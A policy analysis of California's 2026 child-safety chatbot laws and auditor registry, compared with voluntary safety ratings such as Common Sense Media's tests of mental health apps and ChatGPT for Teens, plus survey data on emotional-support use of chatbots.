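
The enacted text contains two audit sections numbered 21814, only one of which can apply. Lawmakers were still working on AB 1405, a separate bill about AI auditors, so they wrote a version for each outcome. The first applies if AB 1405 fails, and the second applies if it becomes law and takes effect by January 1, 2027.

AB 1405 became law on September 9, 2026, a day before Adam's Law. California acts normally take effect on the following January 1, so the second version should apply. That version leaves auditor independence to AB 1405 and omits the first version's rules. Those rules ban financial ties between auditor and company, forbid payment that depends on the result, require the report to explain the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and require the lead auditor to sign under penalty of perjury.

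*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public registry of AI auditors, run by the state's Government Operations Agency. From January 1, 2029, anyone must register before selling or conducting an audit of AI controls required for compliance with state law. Auditors must submit their procedures and the standards they use, but they don't have to pass an exam. The registry must include a notice that a listing is not a state endorsement.

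A registered auditor can't have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though it can accept reasonable pay for the audit. It can't check its own earlier work or staff the audit with anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months. The people on the audit can't negotiate for a job at the company during the audit. They can take one as soon as the audit ends, whereas the 2025 draft would have made them wait a year.

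AB 1405 partly replaces what the second version left out. The audit report must describe the audit's scope, the evidence for its results, and its limitations, including any gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor signs it, but not under penalty of perjury. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead of many of these requirements, and their own licensing board investigates complaints against them. The agency can investigate other auditors for misconduct and remove them from the registry.

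Auditors will do most of the work on the first child safety audits in 2028, before they have to register, because registration becomes compulsory on the day those audits are due. AB 1405's rules on independence apply to registered auditors. An unregistered auditor who finishes in November 2028 would seem to be bound only by the definition in Adam's Law, which requires an "independent third-party auditor" without explaining what independent means. This gap matters less if accounting firms do the first audits, because their professional rules already apply.

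According to CIO Dive, the third act, SB 813, sets out how verification organisations can assess AI systems and models for compliance with state law. The 2025 version of the bill would have rewarded developers whose models were certified by a private body approved by the attorney general. Courts would have presumed that these developers were not liable for harm unless the plaintiff could show otherwise. An audit could then have made it even harder for the families in the chatbot cases to win. CIO Dive's account of the signed act doesn't mention this protection.

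### One company from 2027 to 2030

Suppose a company with $3 billion in annual revenue runs a general-purpose assistant that has been open to teenagers since 2024. Adam's Law covers the assistant because it can remember users and meet their social needs.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | The time limits, crisis protocol and other product rules start to apply. The existing chatbot needs no risk assessment until its first substantial change. |
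| October 2027 | The company releases a new model after assessing the risks itself. |
| By January 1, 2028 | It tests with children and parents whether they can find and use the safety features. The attorney general opens a channel for public complaints. |
| May 2028 | It adds a voice feature that its own assessment rates as riskier for children. It takes steps to reduce the risk and releases the feature. |
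| December 1, 2028 | The auditor delivers the first report. |
| Mid-January 2029 | The attorney general's summary is due. |
| March 1, 2029 | The public summary is due. |
| September 2029 | The company changes the chatbot's personality, decides that this doesn't increase the risk to children, and releases it. |
| December 1, 2030 | The second regular audit is due. |

Neither update gets an outside check before release. The rule on early audits is in the sentence about what follows the first audit, so it probably doesn't apply in May 2028. It does apply by September 2029, but only if the company's own assessment shows an increased risk, so the company decides whether the auditor comes early.

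This is a serious weakness, because a change in a model's personality can do a lot of harm. The lawsuits over GPT-4o are largely about a model that was too eager to agree. If the company in the example made the same mistake in September 2029 and misjudged the risk, teenagers could use the new version for over a year before an auditor had to look at it. Even then, the auditor might find that the company had followed its procedure.

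### What the audit leaves out

The child safety audit's largest omission is adults. Six of the seven users in the November 2025 suits against OpenAI were adults, and the audit would not have required anyone to examine how ChatGPT treated them. SB 243, California's first companion chatbot law, has given adults some protection since January 2026. It requires a published protocol for responding to suicidal users of any age, but it doesn't require an outsider to check whether the protocol works. Oakland Privacy unsuccessfully asked lawmakers to extend Adam's Law to all users.

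The audit also leaves out most companion apps. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 100 such apps in use worldwide. Few of their makers are likely to earn $500 million a year, so until 2032 the audit will mainly apply to companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, and only if they allow children to use their products. Small companies still have to follow the other rules, but they may well be the ones that most need checking. All five sites that gave a reporter false Pennsylvania licence numbers were specialist companion or role-play services.

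The law also doesn't require the auditor to talk to the chatbot. The report must include documentation of the company's tests of its safeguards, but an auditor could meet that requirement without opening an account, running a simulated user or reading any real conversations. A good auditor might do all three. AB 1405 requires the team to have whatever specialist knowledge the audit needs, which could reasonably mean hiring a child psychologist. But a company choosing between bids has little reason to prefer an auditor who insists on hiring one.

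If the auditor skips test conversations with the chatbot, AB 1405 generally requires the report to disclose that limitation. The summary for the attorney general doesn't have to mention it, because Adam's Law determines what the summary must cover. The attorney general's office could therefore read that the company passed and not know that the auditor hadn't tried the chatbot.

### The objections from industry

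Trade groups opposed the audit almost from the start. A coalition of five business groups argued in a letter to the legislature, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), that there are too few qualified auditors and that audits need clear standards, which don't exist for a product's effects on children. The coalition pointed out that researchers who have spent their careers on the subject still disagree, so an auditing firm can hardly settle it.

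Under Adam's Law, auditors check whether the company did its tests, set its limits and followed its crisis protocol. An outsider can check those things without settling how chatbots affect teenagers. The coalition is right that auditors can't measure that effect by reading documents, but its objection is stronger as a warning that people may misread the result. A parent who sees that an app passed its child safety audit may reasonably think someone has found it safe for children.

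The coalition also cited Europe, where the Digital Services Act requires audits of large online platforms. It wrote that companies there had spent millions of dollars on outside fees and had to start the next audit as soon as one ended. A $5 million audit would cost a company at California's threshold 1% of its revenue, but it would have cost Character.AI about 8% of a year's revenue, even at the pace of its best month. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, therefore had a fair complaint that audits would burden small companies disproportionately, though the two-year cycle and the revenue threshold deal with most of it.

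TechNet, another trade group, told the Assembly committee that outside audits don't necessarily make products safer than thorough internal testing does, and that they expose sensitive technical information. It added that lawmakers had removed an audit requirement from SB 243 a year earlier after hearing the same objections. TechNet may be right about safety, since no one has compared audited and unaudited chatbots. Still, a company with thorough internal tests should find the audit fairly easy, and the audit would at least reveal a company that has none.

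The California Society of Certified Public Accountants argued that its members' licences already cover this kind of audit and asked for an exemption from new audit rules. AB 1405 gives the society much of what it wanted. Accountants know how to examine controls and document evidence, but most would need a clinician's help to judge a chatbot's replies.

OpenAI was more supportive than the trade groups. Earlier in 2026, it and the children's group Common Sense Media had proposed a ballot measure on chatbots that included audits, but they dropped it after other advocates objected to a company helping to write its own regulation. On August 31, as the bill reached its final votes, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) listed independent audits among the requirements that the company strongly supported.

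### How the audit got weaker

By then there was less to object to, because the final version of the bill is much less strict on companies than the late June version described in the Assembly committee's analysis.

| | June 2026 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Audit | Every year | Every two years, or before some risky updates |
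| Rules for auditors | Regulations from the attorney general | Mainly AB 1405 |
| Full report | Goes to the attorney general automatically | The attorney general can request it for cause |
| Researchers | Could apply for access | No special access |
| Public information | Yearly report from the attorney general | Each company's own summary |
| Companies under $500 million | Included | Exempt until 2032 |

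Oakland Privacy, which wanted a stronger bill overall, had itself recommended audits every two years, so not every change was a concession to industry. The exemption for small companies also has a practical benefit, since new auditors can learn by auditing a few large products before the market has to supply many more auditors.

The loss of the yearly public report is harder to defend. It would have summarized each audit, described common failures across the industry and given advice to parents. The Senate's appropriations committee expected the attorney general to face "major" yearly costs for producing it, which may explain why it was dropped. But private auditors only save the state the work of inspecting. Someone still has to read the reports, compare the companies and notice when a whole industry makes the same mistake, and the final law doesn't assign that job to anyone.

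The Assembly amended the bill on August 17 and again on August 28, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reports that the last amendments narrowed when families could sue, and that OpenAI's chief executive had tried to speak to Governor Gavin Newsom that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly, and nobody has shown that the attempt changed the text. The final law doesn't list punitive damages, which the June draft had allowed, and it requires a family claiming emotional harm to show serious distress.

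### What children's advocates wanted

Many children's advocates cared more about what chatbots are allowed to do than about who checks them. In 2025 they backed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it could amount to a total ban for minors. Adam's Law instead requires reasonable measures, which is an easier standard for companies to meet and means auditors judge effort more than results.

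The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), lists the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego among the bill's opponents. By July the institute was offering its support if lawmakers borrowed from a New York bill that built on AB 1064. A teachers' union wanted a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children.

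They got part of this. The final list of 14 behaviours includes romantic interest, claims of a special understanding of the child and encouragement to rely on the chatbot emotionally. None of these appears in the committee's account of the June draft. The final list doesn't ban simulated friendship. So over the summer the rules for chatbots became stricter in some respects, but the outside check on those rules became weaker.

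The bill passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Adam Raine's parents call the bill a "serious and much needed step forward" in the same document. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that it had broader support than the social media restrictions Newsom signed the same day.

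### Other states and Congress

Most state chatbot laws rely on companies to check themselves. From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to send California's Office of Suicide Prevention yearly figures on crisis referrals, but no outsider has to verify them. Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction withdrew their support for the bill after lawmakers weakened it, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025*.

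Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users, and it leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Washington passed a companion chatbot law in 2026 and enforces it through consumer protection suits. Unlike the California audit, both laws protect adults as well as children, but neither requires an outside audit. Illinois requires audits of the developers of the most advanced models, but those audits cover catastrophic risks, not conversations with distressed users.

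Congress could override (preempt) state laws like these. When Newsom signed the California acts, Congress had passed no national AI law, and he asked for one. OpenAI also said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told CIO Dive that the acts on auditors were a first step towards a system with more required audits, and that such a system would work best with agreed standards.

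President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a proposal for a federal law to replace many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, and this one said the proposal should not preempt state child safety laws. That exception seems to cover Adam's Law, but it doesn't expressly stop the task force from challenging the law in court. Companies could also sue under the First Amendment, as they did over California's earlier law on the design of children's online services.

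AB 1405 is in a weaker position because it covers AI audits in general and isn't specific to children. If Congress displaced AB 1405 but spared Adam's Law, the child safety audits would continue. But the version of that law's audit section with its own independence rules applies only if AB 1405 never took effect, so those rules would not apply.

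## The case for voluntary testing, ratings and standards

Anyone who can open an account can test a chatbot and publish the results, without waiting for Congress, a state legislature or a court. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, on August 18, 2026, and Common Sense Media published a rating of it seven weeks later. The first audits under Adam's Law are due more than two years after that rating.

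Supporters of this approach value speed because chatbots change often. If a new model has a new fault, a tester can add a question about it the following week, while California would have to amend a statute to change its one-hour limit on children's conversations. A tester can also rate an app from any country without working out which regulator covers it. A bad rating leaves the product on sale, so its maker can improve it while parents and schools decide for themselves whether to use it. This matters in a young market, where the safest design may be one that legislators have not yet considered.

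### How a rating scheme works

Common Sense Media has rated films, games and apps for parents for more than 20 years, and AI products since 2024. In May 2026 it opened a Youth AI Safety Institute, which it compares to the organisations that crash-test cars (Common Sense Media, 2026).

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute writes its own criteria after consulting specialists in child development and mental health. Bruce Reed, who runs Common Sense Media's AI work, thinks writing the criteria is harder than testing. In *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026), he says companies can't set the standards because people don't trust them to decide what is acceptable for children.

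Human testers talk to the product as a child might and try to provoke failures. Once they trust a set of questions, they turn it into automated tests, according to Common Sense Media's *AI products need a key benchmark*. AI developers will be able to run the institute's open-source tests on their own models.

The institute has a budget of $20 million a year from philanthropists and companies. Its corporate funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest. Common Sense Media acknowledges that some funders make products it tests. It says the funders have no control over what it publishes, and it keeps their current employees off its advisory board.

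The public gets a scorecard and a report with the methods and results. A product that fails faces no penalty. Reed hopes companies will fix the problems themselves, and says that otherwise it will be up to parents and legislators.

### Five mental health apps

The institute's most detailed test of therapy apps ran from January 15 to April 29, 2026. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* covers three apps anyone could download (Earkick, Wysa and Youper) and two that schools provide to students (Alongside and Sonar).

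Five researchers and evaluators ran the test, using accounts for children aged 8 to 15. They had one account on each app except Alongside, where they had three, for ages 8, 11 and 15. They started with everyday troubles, such as stress at school or arguments with parents, and moved on to suicidal thoughts, self-harm, eating disorders, mania and psychosis. In all, they covered 13 conditions in more than 3,100 exchanges. Psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab reviewed every transcript and judged whether the app had noticed the danger, stayed within proper boundaries and referred the child to suitable help.

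| Level of risk | Sonar | Alongside | Wysa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | Minimal | Low | Unacceptable |
| Keeping children safe | Minimal | Low | Unacceptable |
| Effectiveness | Low | Low | High |
| Fairness | Minimal | Low | High |
| Putting people first | Minimal | Low | Unacceptable |
| Supporting human connection | Minimal | Low | Unacceptable |
| Trustworthiness | Low | Low | High |
| Use of data | Minimal | Minimal | High |
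| Transparency and accountability | Low | Low | Unacceptable |

Wysa has more than 6 million users and accepts them from age 13, but it never asked the testers their age. It answered a minor's romantic messages with "Age is just a number", praised weight loss after several signs of an eating disorder, and treated a symptom of psychosis as a source of creativity. When a tester expressed suicidal intent, Wysa offered a menu that included "You misunderstood", and choosing that option ended the crisis response. The rating applies only to this consumer app, not the separate version Wysa sells to schools and health boards.

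The school-based apps did far better. When the researchers simulated a crisis on either one, a real person phoned the guardian listed on the test account within 15 minutes of the first disclosure and notified the school. Sonar's coach kept talking to the supposed student and explained that the call was happening. In the most serious simulation on Alongside, staff also began the report to authorities that the law requires when a child may be in danger.

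But the table makes these results look more informative about chatbots than they are. At Sonar, a human coach sends every message, and the AI only suggests wording and flags concerns. Alongside does have a chatbot, which alerts school staff when a conversation looks risky, but it labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None". Common Sense Media attributes the better ratings to the people behind the apps, not to better AI. Few teenagers can get that kind of help. Sonar serves about 25,000 young people in nine states, and teenagers can sign up only if their school has.

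The 15-minute finding also rests on a handful of simulated crises. It doesn't show what would happen at night or on a weekend, and Common Sense Media advises parents to ask schools about cover after hours. The researchers also didn't measure whether either app helps teenagers get better. The largest study of Alongside found that students' distress fell after one month, but by the third month the improvement remained only among those who were most distressed at the start. It found little effect on depression, anxiety or loneliness, so the app's good score for effectiveness looks generous.

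Earkick and Youper have no published scores because both apps disappeared from app stores in April. Youper disappeared shortly after Common Sense Media sent all five companies its preliminary findings. Neither company publicly explained why its app disappeared, so the timing may be a coincidence. Their users, more than 3 million by the companies' count, got no notice or referral to other care.

### Reviews by the health sector

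Health services have had their own app reviewers for years. ORCHA, a British company, has assessed thousands of health apps for privacy, clinical backing and ease of use. An international specification, ISO/TS 82304-2, sets out questions for a similar review and a graded label like the energy label on a refrigerator. The American Psychiatric Association publishes questions that clinicians can work through before recommending an app, starting with who made it and what happens to the patient's data, but it doesn't grade apps itself.

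These schemes suit apps with fixed content. A reviewer who has checked a privacy policy or a clinical study can rely on the result until the maker changes something, but a chatbot may answer the same question well one day and badly the next. Wysa has dozens of peer-reviewed publications and a Breakthrough Device designation from the FDA, which speeds up review but isn't an approval. A reviewer who looked only at its documents might well have been impressed, but the failures appeared when someone posing as a 13-year-old exchanged messages with it.

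Reviewers have missed simpler problems too. In 2015, researchers led by Kit Huckvale tested 79 apps from a library that England's National Health Service had accredited. Of the 35 that sent identifying information over the internet, 23 did not encrypt it.

The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' group, is asking for laws. In *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait*, its chief executive, Whyte, calls on Congress to require crisis detection, strict limits on data collection and continued monitoring after launch. Whyte also wants the FDA to review any chatbot that diagnoses or treats.

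### Parental controls, pledges and targeted rules

ITIF, a technology think tank, would leave more decisions to parents and companies. Ambrose, writing for ITIF, argues that a feature that harms one child may help another, and that parents can judge this better than legislatures can. A broad duty to prevent harm could also backfire, because a company afraid of lawsuits may stop its chatbot from discussing suicide or sexuality. A ban would cut children off from support when no adult is available.

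Ambrose wants companies, with clinicians' help, to agree on shared standards for matters such as how a chatbot responds to self-harm. Some companies have already adopted their own rules. Meta doesn't let teenagers use its AI characters unless a parent approves, and OpenAI estimates users' ages and adjusts its models' behaviour accordingly.

The case for voluntary measures allows for some regulation. Ambrose wants Congress to require phones and computers to offer a setting that marks the user as a child, and to require apps with age-restricted content to check it. She supports the crisis-referral duties in SB 243 and praises a Utah law that requires testing to show that a mental health chatbot poses no greater risk than a human therapist. Her objections to Adam's Law would mostly concern time limits and flattery.

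Her argument against banning flattery is weak because people can like replies that harm them, such as warm agreement with a delusion. She cites research showing that people prefer flattering models even when the advice is bad, and concludes that a ban would remove what many users come for. A parental control that reduces flattery might help some children, but it would do nothing for an adult with delusions who lives alone.

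Critics of self-regulation include conservatives. The America First Policy Institute concludes that self-regulation has not kept children adequately safe, and wants Congress to make AI companies publish regular child safety disclosures.

Company pledges give testers something specific to check. OpenAI's published rules for users under 18 state that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT after the teen version launched and found that it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person. A consumer protection agency might treat a broken public promise as deception. But a company can withdraw its promise, and the attorneys general feared that a buyer of Character.AI would remove its limits on minors.

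### What crash ratings did for cars

*Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) proposes a European rating for AI companions modelled on Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars since 1997. Until then, European law required only a basic frontal crash test, and buyers had almost no way to tell a car that barely passed from one that was much safer. Euro NCAP ran tougher tests and published the results as star ratings.

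Euro NCAP's star ratings gave manufacturers more to gain from making cars safer. When the Rover 100 got one star in 1997, demand collapsed and its maker stopped producing it. Private buyers, insurers and company fleet managers all took notice of the ratings. Euro NCAP kept updating its tests, and the share of models with top ratings rose steeply, although carmakers had insisted that there was little room for improvement. Some manufacturers that had resisted the programme eventually paid to have their own cars tested.

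The improvement seems to have carried over to real roads. Goutbeek cites a 2010 study by Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall in which the proportion of serious injuries was 23% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars. Euro NCAP itself estimates that it helped save 78,000 lives in its first 20 years. That figure is less certain, because roads, laws and emergency care were improving at the same time.

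For chatbots, Goutbeek imagines a team of clinicians, child development experts, social scientists and computer scientists testing the same products that consumers use. They would examine how chatbots respond to crises, whether they flatter users or make them feel guilty for trying to leave, and whether safeguards weaken in long conversations or in languages other than English. The EU's AI Office or a new nonprofit could host the programme, or a few governments could start testing themselves, as Britain's transport department did with cars. The planned Digital Fairness Act could forbid companies from obstructing the tests and require them to show consumers their results. Companies would then have to accept being rated, but could still choose whether to improve.

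The comparison with cars has limits. A chatbot's maker can change its behaviour overnight after a test, which a carmaker can't do to a car's frame. A dummy's injuries also predict a driver's fairly well, but they may be a poor guide to the injuries of people the test doesn't represent. *Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers* examined fatal US crashes and found no link between a car's side-impact rating and whether adults in the back survived a hit on their side. Only 172 of these passengers were in rated cars, so the finding is tentative. Still, a chatbot rating based on a simulated 13-year-old may be just as uninformative about a 70-year-old widower.

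Demand is probably the biggest difference between cars and chatbots, since nobody wants a car that crumples but many people want a chatbot that adores them. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which many of the lawsuits describe as dangerously flattering. Users attached to the model protested so strongly that the company brought it back within days. A bad safety rating might not have put those users off.

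Ratings may therefore work better on institutions that buy for other people. A school district can refuse to sign a contract until it has seen how an app handles a crisis, much as a fleet manager can refuse to buy two-star cars. Schools were the customers for both apps that did well in Common Sense Media's test. That doesn't prove that their demands made the apps safer, but relying on institutional buyers to use ratings is more promising than relying on lonely teenagers to look them up.

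### Ways around a rating

A company can't easily stop a tester from using a public account, but it can refuse to share anything else. It can also forbid systematic testing in its terms of service or block testers' accounts, which is why Goutbeek wants a law against obstruction.

A company can also advertise only the benchmark on which it scores well. Several public benchmarks cover mental health conversations, including VERA-MH, which uses simulated users to check how chatbots handle suicide risk. In *ARI Calls for AI Evaluations*, Nonnecke, Maloney and Llubani recommend that two US government bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, develop national benchmarks for children's safety. Companies would find it harder to choose a favorable test if everyone expected the same one.

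An accurate passing result can also mislead people if they think it covers more than it does. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens reliably refused explicit sexual role play. OpenAI could truthfully advertise that result without mentioning the failures in the same assessment. A parent who sees a privacy seal on a therapy app may assume that someone has also evaluated the therapy itself.

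The ratings parents are most likely to see are the age ratings in app stores, which can be badly wrong. Apple's App Store listed Wysa as suitable from age 9, although Wysa's own terms set the minimum at 13. It gave the same rating to Youper, which its makers had designed for adults.

### Whether a rating has changed a chatbot

There is little evidence so far that voluntary ratings have led companies to change their products. In November 2025, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unacceptable for teenagers seeking mental health support. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens nine months later, but by then it also faced about two dozen lawsuits and a bill in California, so the launch can't be credited largely to the rating.

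The launch did allow an unusually good test. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that its researchers had tested ChatGPT with teenagers' accounts in July and early August. After August 18 they ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts, more than 4,000 in total. Some protections held up, others failed, and some had become worse. The new version failed to refer teenagers to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have. The institute requires a score of 95% on each of five severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe.

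OpenAI disputed the findings. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's reply that its own, larger data showed crisis hotlines appearing more often for users under 18 during the same period. Both could be right, because an increase in referrals doesn't show how many the chatbot still missed. OpenAI's conversation logs could settle this, but Common Sense Media doesn't have them.

Common Sense Media and OpenAI also disagree about parental alerts. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, for up to an hour, and no alert reached the parent. Alerts came only on accounts that already had weeks of such conversations, so Common Sense Media suspects that the system responds more to a teenager's history than to the severity of a message. OpenAI says that much of the testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished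 linking, which can take several hours. The results fit either explanation, because the older accounts would have finished linking long before. Common Sense Media could test OpenAI's explanation without its permission by linking new accounts, waiting a day and repeating the conversations.

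## Should a chatbot be judged by its maker's claims or by how people use it?

The five candidates would not all check the same chatbots. A health regulator starts from what the maker says its product is for, while California's companion chatbot laws start from what the product can do. Some critics want oversight to depend on actual use, so that if thousands of suicidal people write to a homework assistant, somebody checks how it replies, however it is advertised.

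### One model, three products

Suppose a company sells one language model as a study helper, a companion and a treatment for depression. All three versions remember earlier conversations and will chat about anything. A 16-year-old tells each one that she can't see the point of going on.

| | Study helper | Companion | Depression treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review before sale | No | No, while the company makes no medical claims | Yes |
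| California's companion chatbot laws | Probably, because it can also meet social needs | Yes | Probably, for the same reason |
| New York's companion chatbot law | Probably not, if the company designs and markets it mainly for research | Yes | Depends on the design |
| Consumer protection law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lawsuits after harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A user may get the same reply, word for word, from three chatbots when only one is sold as a treatment. The company would have had to show a regulator that the treatment was safe and effective, but nobody would have asked for that evidence about the other two. The company could also avoid the review by selling the treatment as a companion with no medical purpose.

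The companion laws have their own exemptions. SB 243 exempts chatbots that people use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. Because of the word "only", a study helper that also discusses a break-up would seem to lose the exemption. New York's exemption depends partly on the maker's claims, because it covers systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

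### How many people seek emotional support from chatbots

The best American figures come from two large Pew Research Center surveys. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) covers adults, and *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) covers teenagers. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a third survey, which includes both teenagers and young adults. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) includes a survey of British adults, with a sample matched to the census.

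| People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Do you ever use chatbots "for emotional support or advice"? "For companionship"? | 10% and 4% |
| 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, autumn 2025 | Have you ever used chatbots to "get emotional support or advice"? For "casual conversation"? | 12% and 16% |
| 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, November 2025 | Have you ever asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed? | 19.2% |
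| 2,028 UK adults | Have you used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year? | 33%, including 8% who did so weekly |

Young adults get emotional support from chatbots more than older adults do. One in five Americans under 30 does so, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

General assistants have far more users than companion apps. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT and 3% use Character.AI. Among American teenagers, 59% use ChatGPT, according to a Pew survey that *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites. These figures don't show which products people use for comfort, because Pew asked about products and purposes separately. However, JCOTS cites a UK government report which found that people who seek emotional support from AI disproportionately use general assistants,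 and that only 5% used a chatbot marketed for companionship. It also cites a survey of British teenagers in which 78% named ChatGPT as their preferred "companion".

### Why the estimates differ

Other surveys have found much higher rates. OPEN MINDS's *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports that, of 507 US adults surveyed in December 2025, 53.6% said they used chatbots to manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites a global survey that put use for emotional support at 70.5%. The 53.6% figure is very hard to reconcile with Pew's finding two months later that only 49% of American adults used chatbots for any purpose.

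The estimates differ partly because the surveys sampled different groups. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* describes a survey of 499 adults who all reported having a mental health condition and were not randomly selected. Of these, 48.7% reported using tools such as ChatGPT for mental health help. Pew recruits its panel by random sampling, so its figures are a better guide to the whole population.

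Pew's 10% of adults is also 20% of chatbot users, so the choice of denominator can double the reported figure. JCOTS reports that 14% of adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, apparently by adding Pew's 10% and 4%. That sum double-counts anyone who gave both answers, so the true share is between 10% and 14%.

The wording of survey questions matters at least as much. A student who asks ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam would count in the survey by McBain and colleagues, but might not tell Pew that she had sought emotional support. The McBain survey also includes people aged 18 to 21, of whom 24.1% had asked for such advice. The British question adds social interaction, which probably includes a lot of idle chat. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, list an even looser measure, in which 42% of US teenagers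 said that they or someone they knew had had an AI companion in the past year.

People may also not recognise that they are using a chatbot for companionship. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 11.8% of participants picked companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "companion" when they described the relationship in their own words. Of those who picked another main reason, 47.8% had at least one companion-like conversation.

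Teenagers have another reason not to disclose that they use chatbots for support. Both American youth surveys reached minors through their parents, and 449 parents refused to let Pew contact their child. McClain and colleagues found that 58% of parents would not be okay with their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot. McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it, so both youth figures could easily be too low.

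The safest estimate is that about one in ten American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice. For teenagers, the share is somewhere between one in eight and one in five. None of these surveys counts people in crisis separately, so "emotional support or advice" covers both a suicidal man and a woman who wants help wording an apology to her sister.

### The argument for going by claims

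Before a product launches, the company and the regulator know what the company has claimed about it, but they can't know what millions of people will type. If the law depended on use, a company could release a lawful study helper in September and unknowingly be selling an unapproved medical device by December because people had started using it differently.

Judging chatbots by use would also extend regulation far beyond loneliness and depression. Gottfried and colleagues found that 42% of chatbot users get medical advice from chatbots and 40% get diet and fitness information, both about twice the share who seek emotional support. If use alone decided the matter, every popular assistant would be a medical device on several grounds. The FDA, which has not yet authorized any chatbot for a psychiatric illness, would then have to review significant changes to software that 86% of users consult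 to look things up.

Privacy is a stronger reason to judge a chatbot by its maker's claims than supporters of that approach usually say. A regulator can judge the claims by reading the company's advertisements, but to judge use, someone has to find out what people write in private. The people whose messages matter most also have the most to lose if those messages are exposed.

### The argument for going by use

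Most people who seek comfort from a chatbot seem to use a product that makes no health claims, so a rule based on such claims would not cover them. Refoua, Gigi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, want rules that explicitly cover general assistants. In their study of 584 users of generative AI, 29.3% had used it for emotional support or coping advice, including 47.0% of those in severe psychological distress. A rule based on claims is therefore more likely to miss people in severe distress, who most need protection.

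Companies can foresee this use. Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation*, describe "function creep", in which people who come to trust a chatbot with small matters start to bring it serious ones. They blame the makers, who build chatbots to sound caring and sell them as good for nearly anything. OpenAI's chief executive has compared ChatGPT to having a team of PhD-level experts in your pocket, so a user could reasonably expect it to have a psychologist's expertise. Liability law already takes foreseeable use into account.

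Judging chatbots by their makers' claims also rewards companies for not saying whom their products are for. A company that says its chatbot is for depressed people, hires psychiatrists and runs a trial takes on years of regulatory work, while a competitor with the same users can make no such claim and launch immediately. Illinois's ban on AI therapy fits this pattern, since Ash ceased to be available in the state while general assistants remained available.

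The evidence on use shows that somebody should check how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, but not that it needs a clinical trial, which is a much larger demand. Some proposals go well beyond such a check. Dignum and colleagues would have chatbots erase past chats, cap daily use and avoid simulating empathy, which would make an assistant worse for the many people who use it for work. They concede that frustrated users may move to services without these limits.

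### The lobbying over exemptions

Much of the lobbying in 2026 has concerned who a law covers and when its duties begin. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined similar chatbot bills in six states. Hawaii's bill would apply its disclosure rules for children only when a company has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, and Arizona's would do so only when the minor has an account. Safety advocates object that a company could ignore strong signs that a user was a child, particularly one without an account. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, also dislikes these provisions, but for different reasons.

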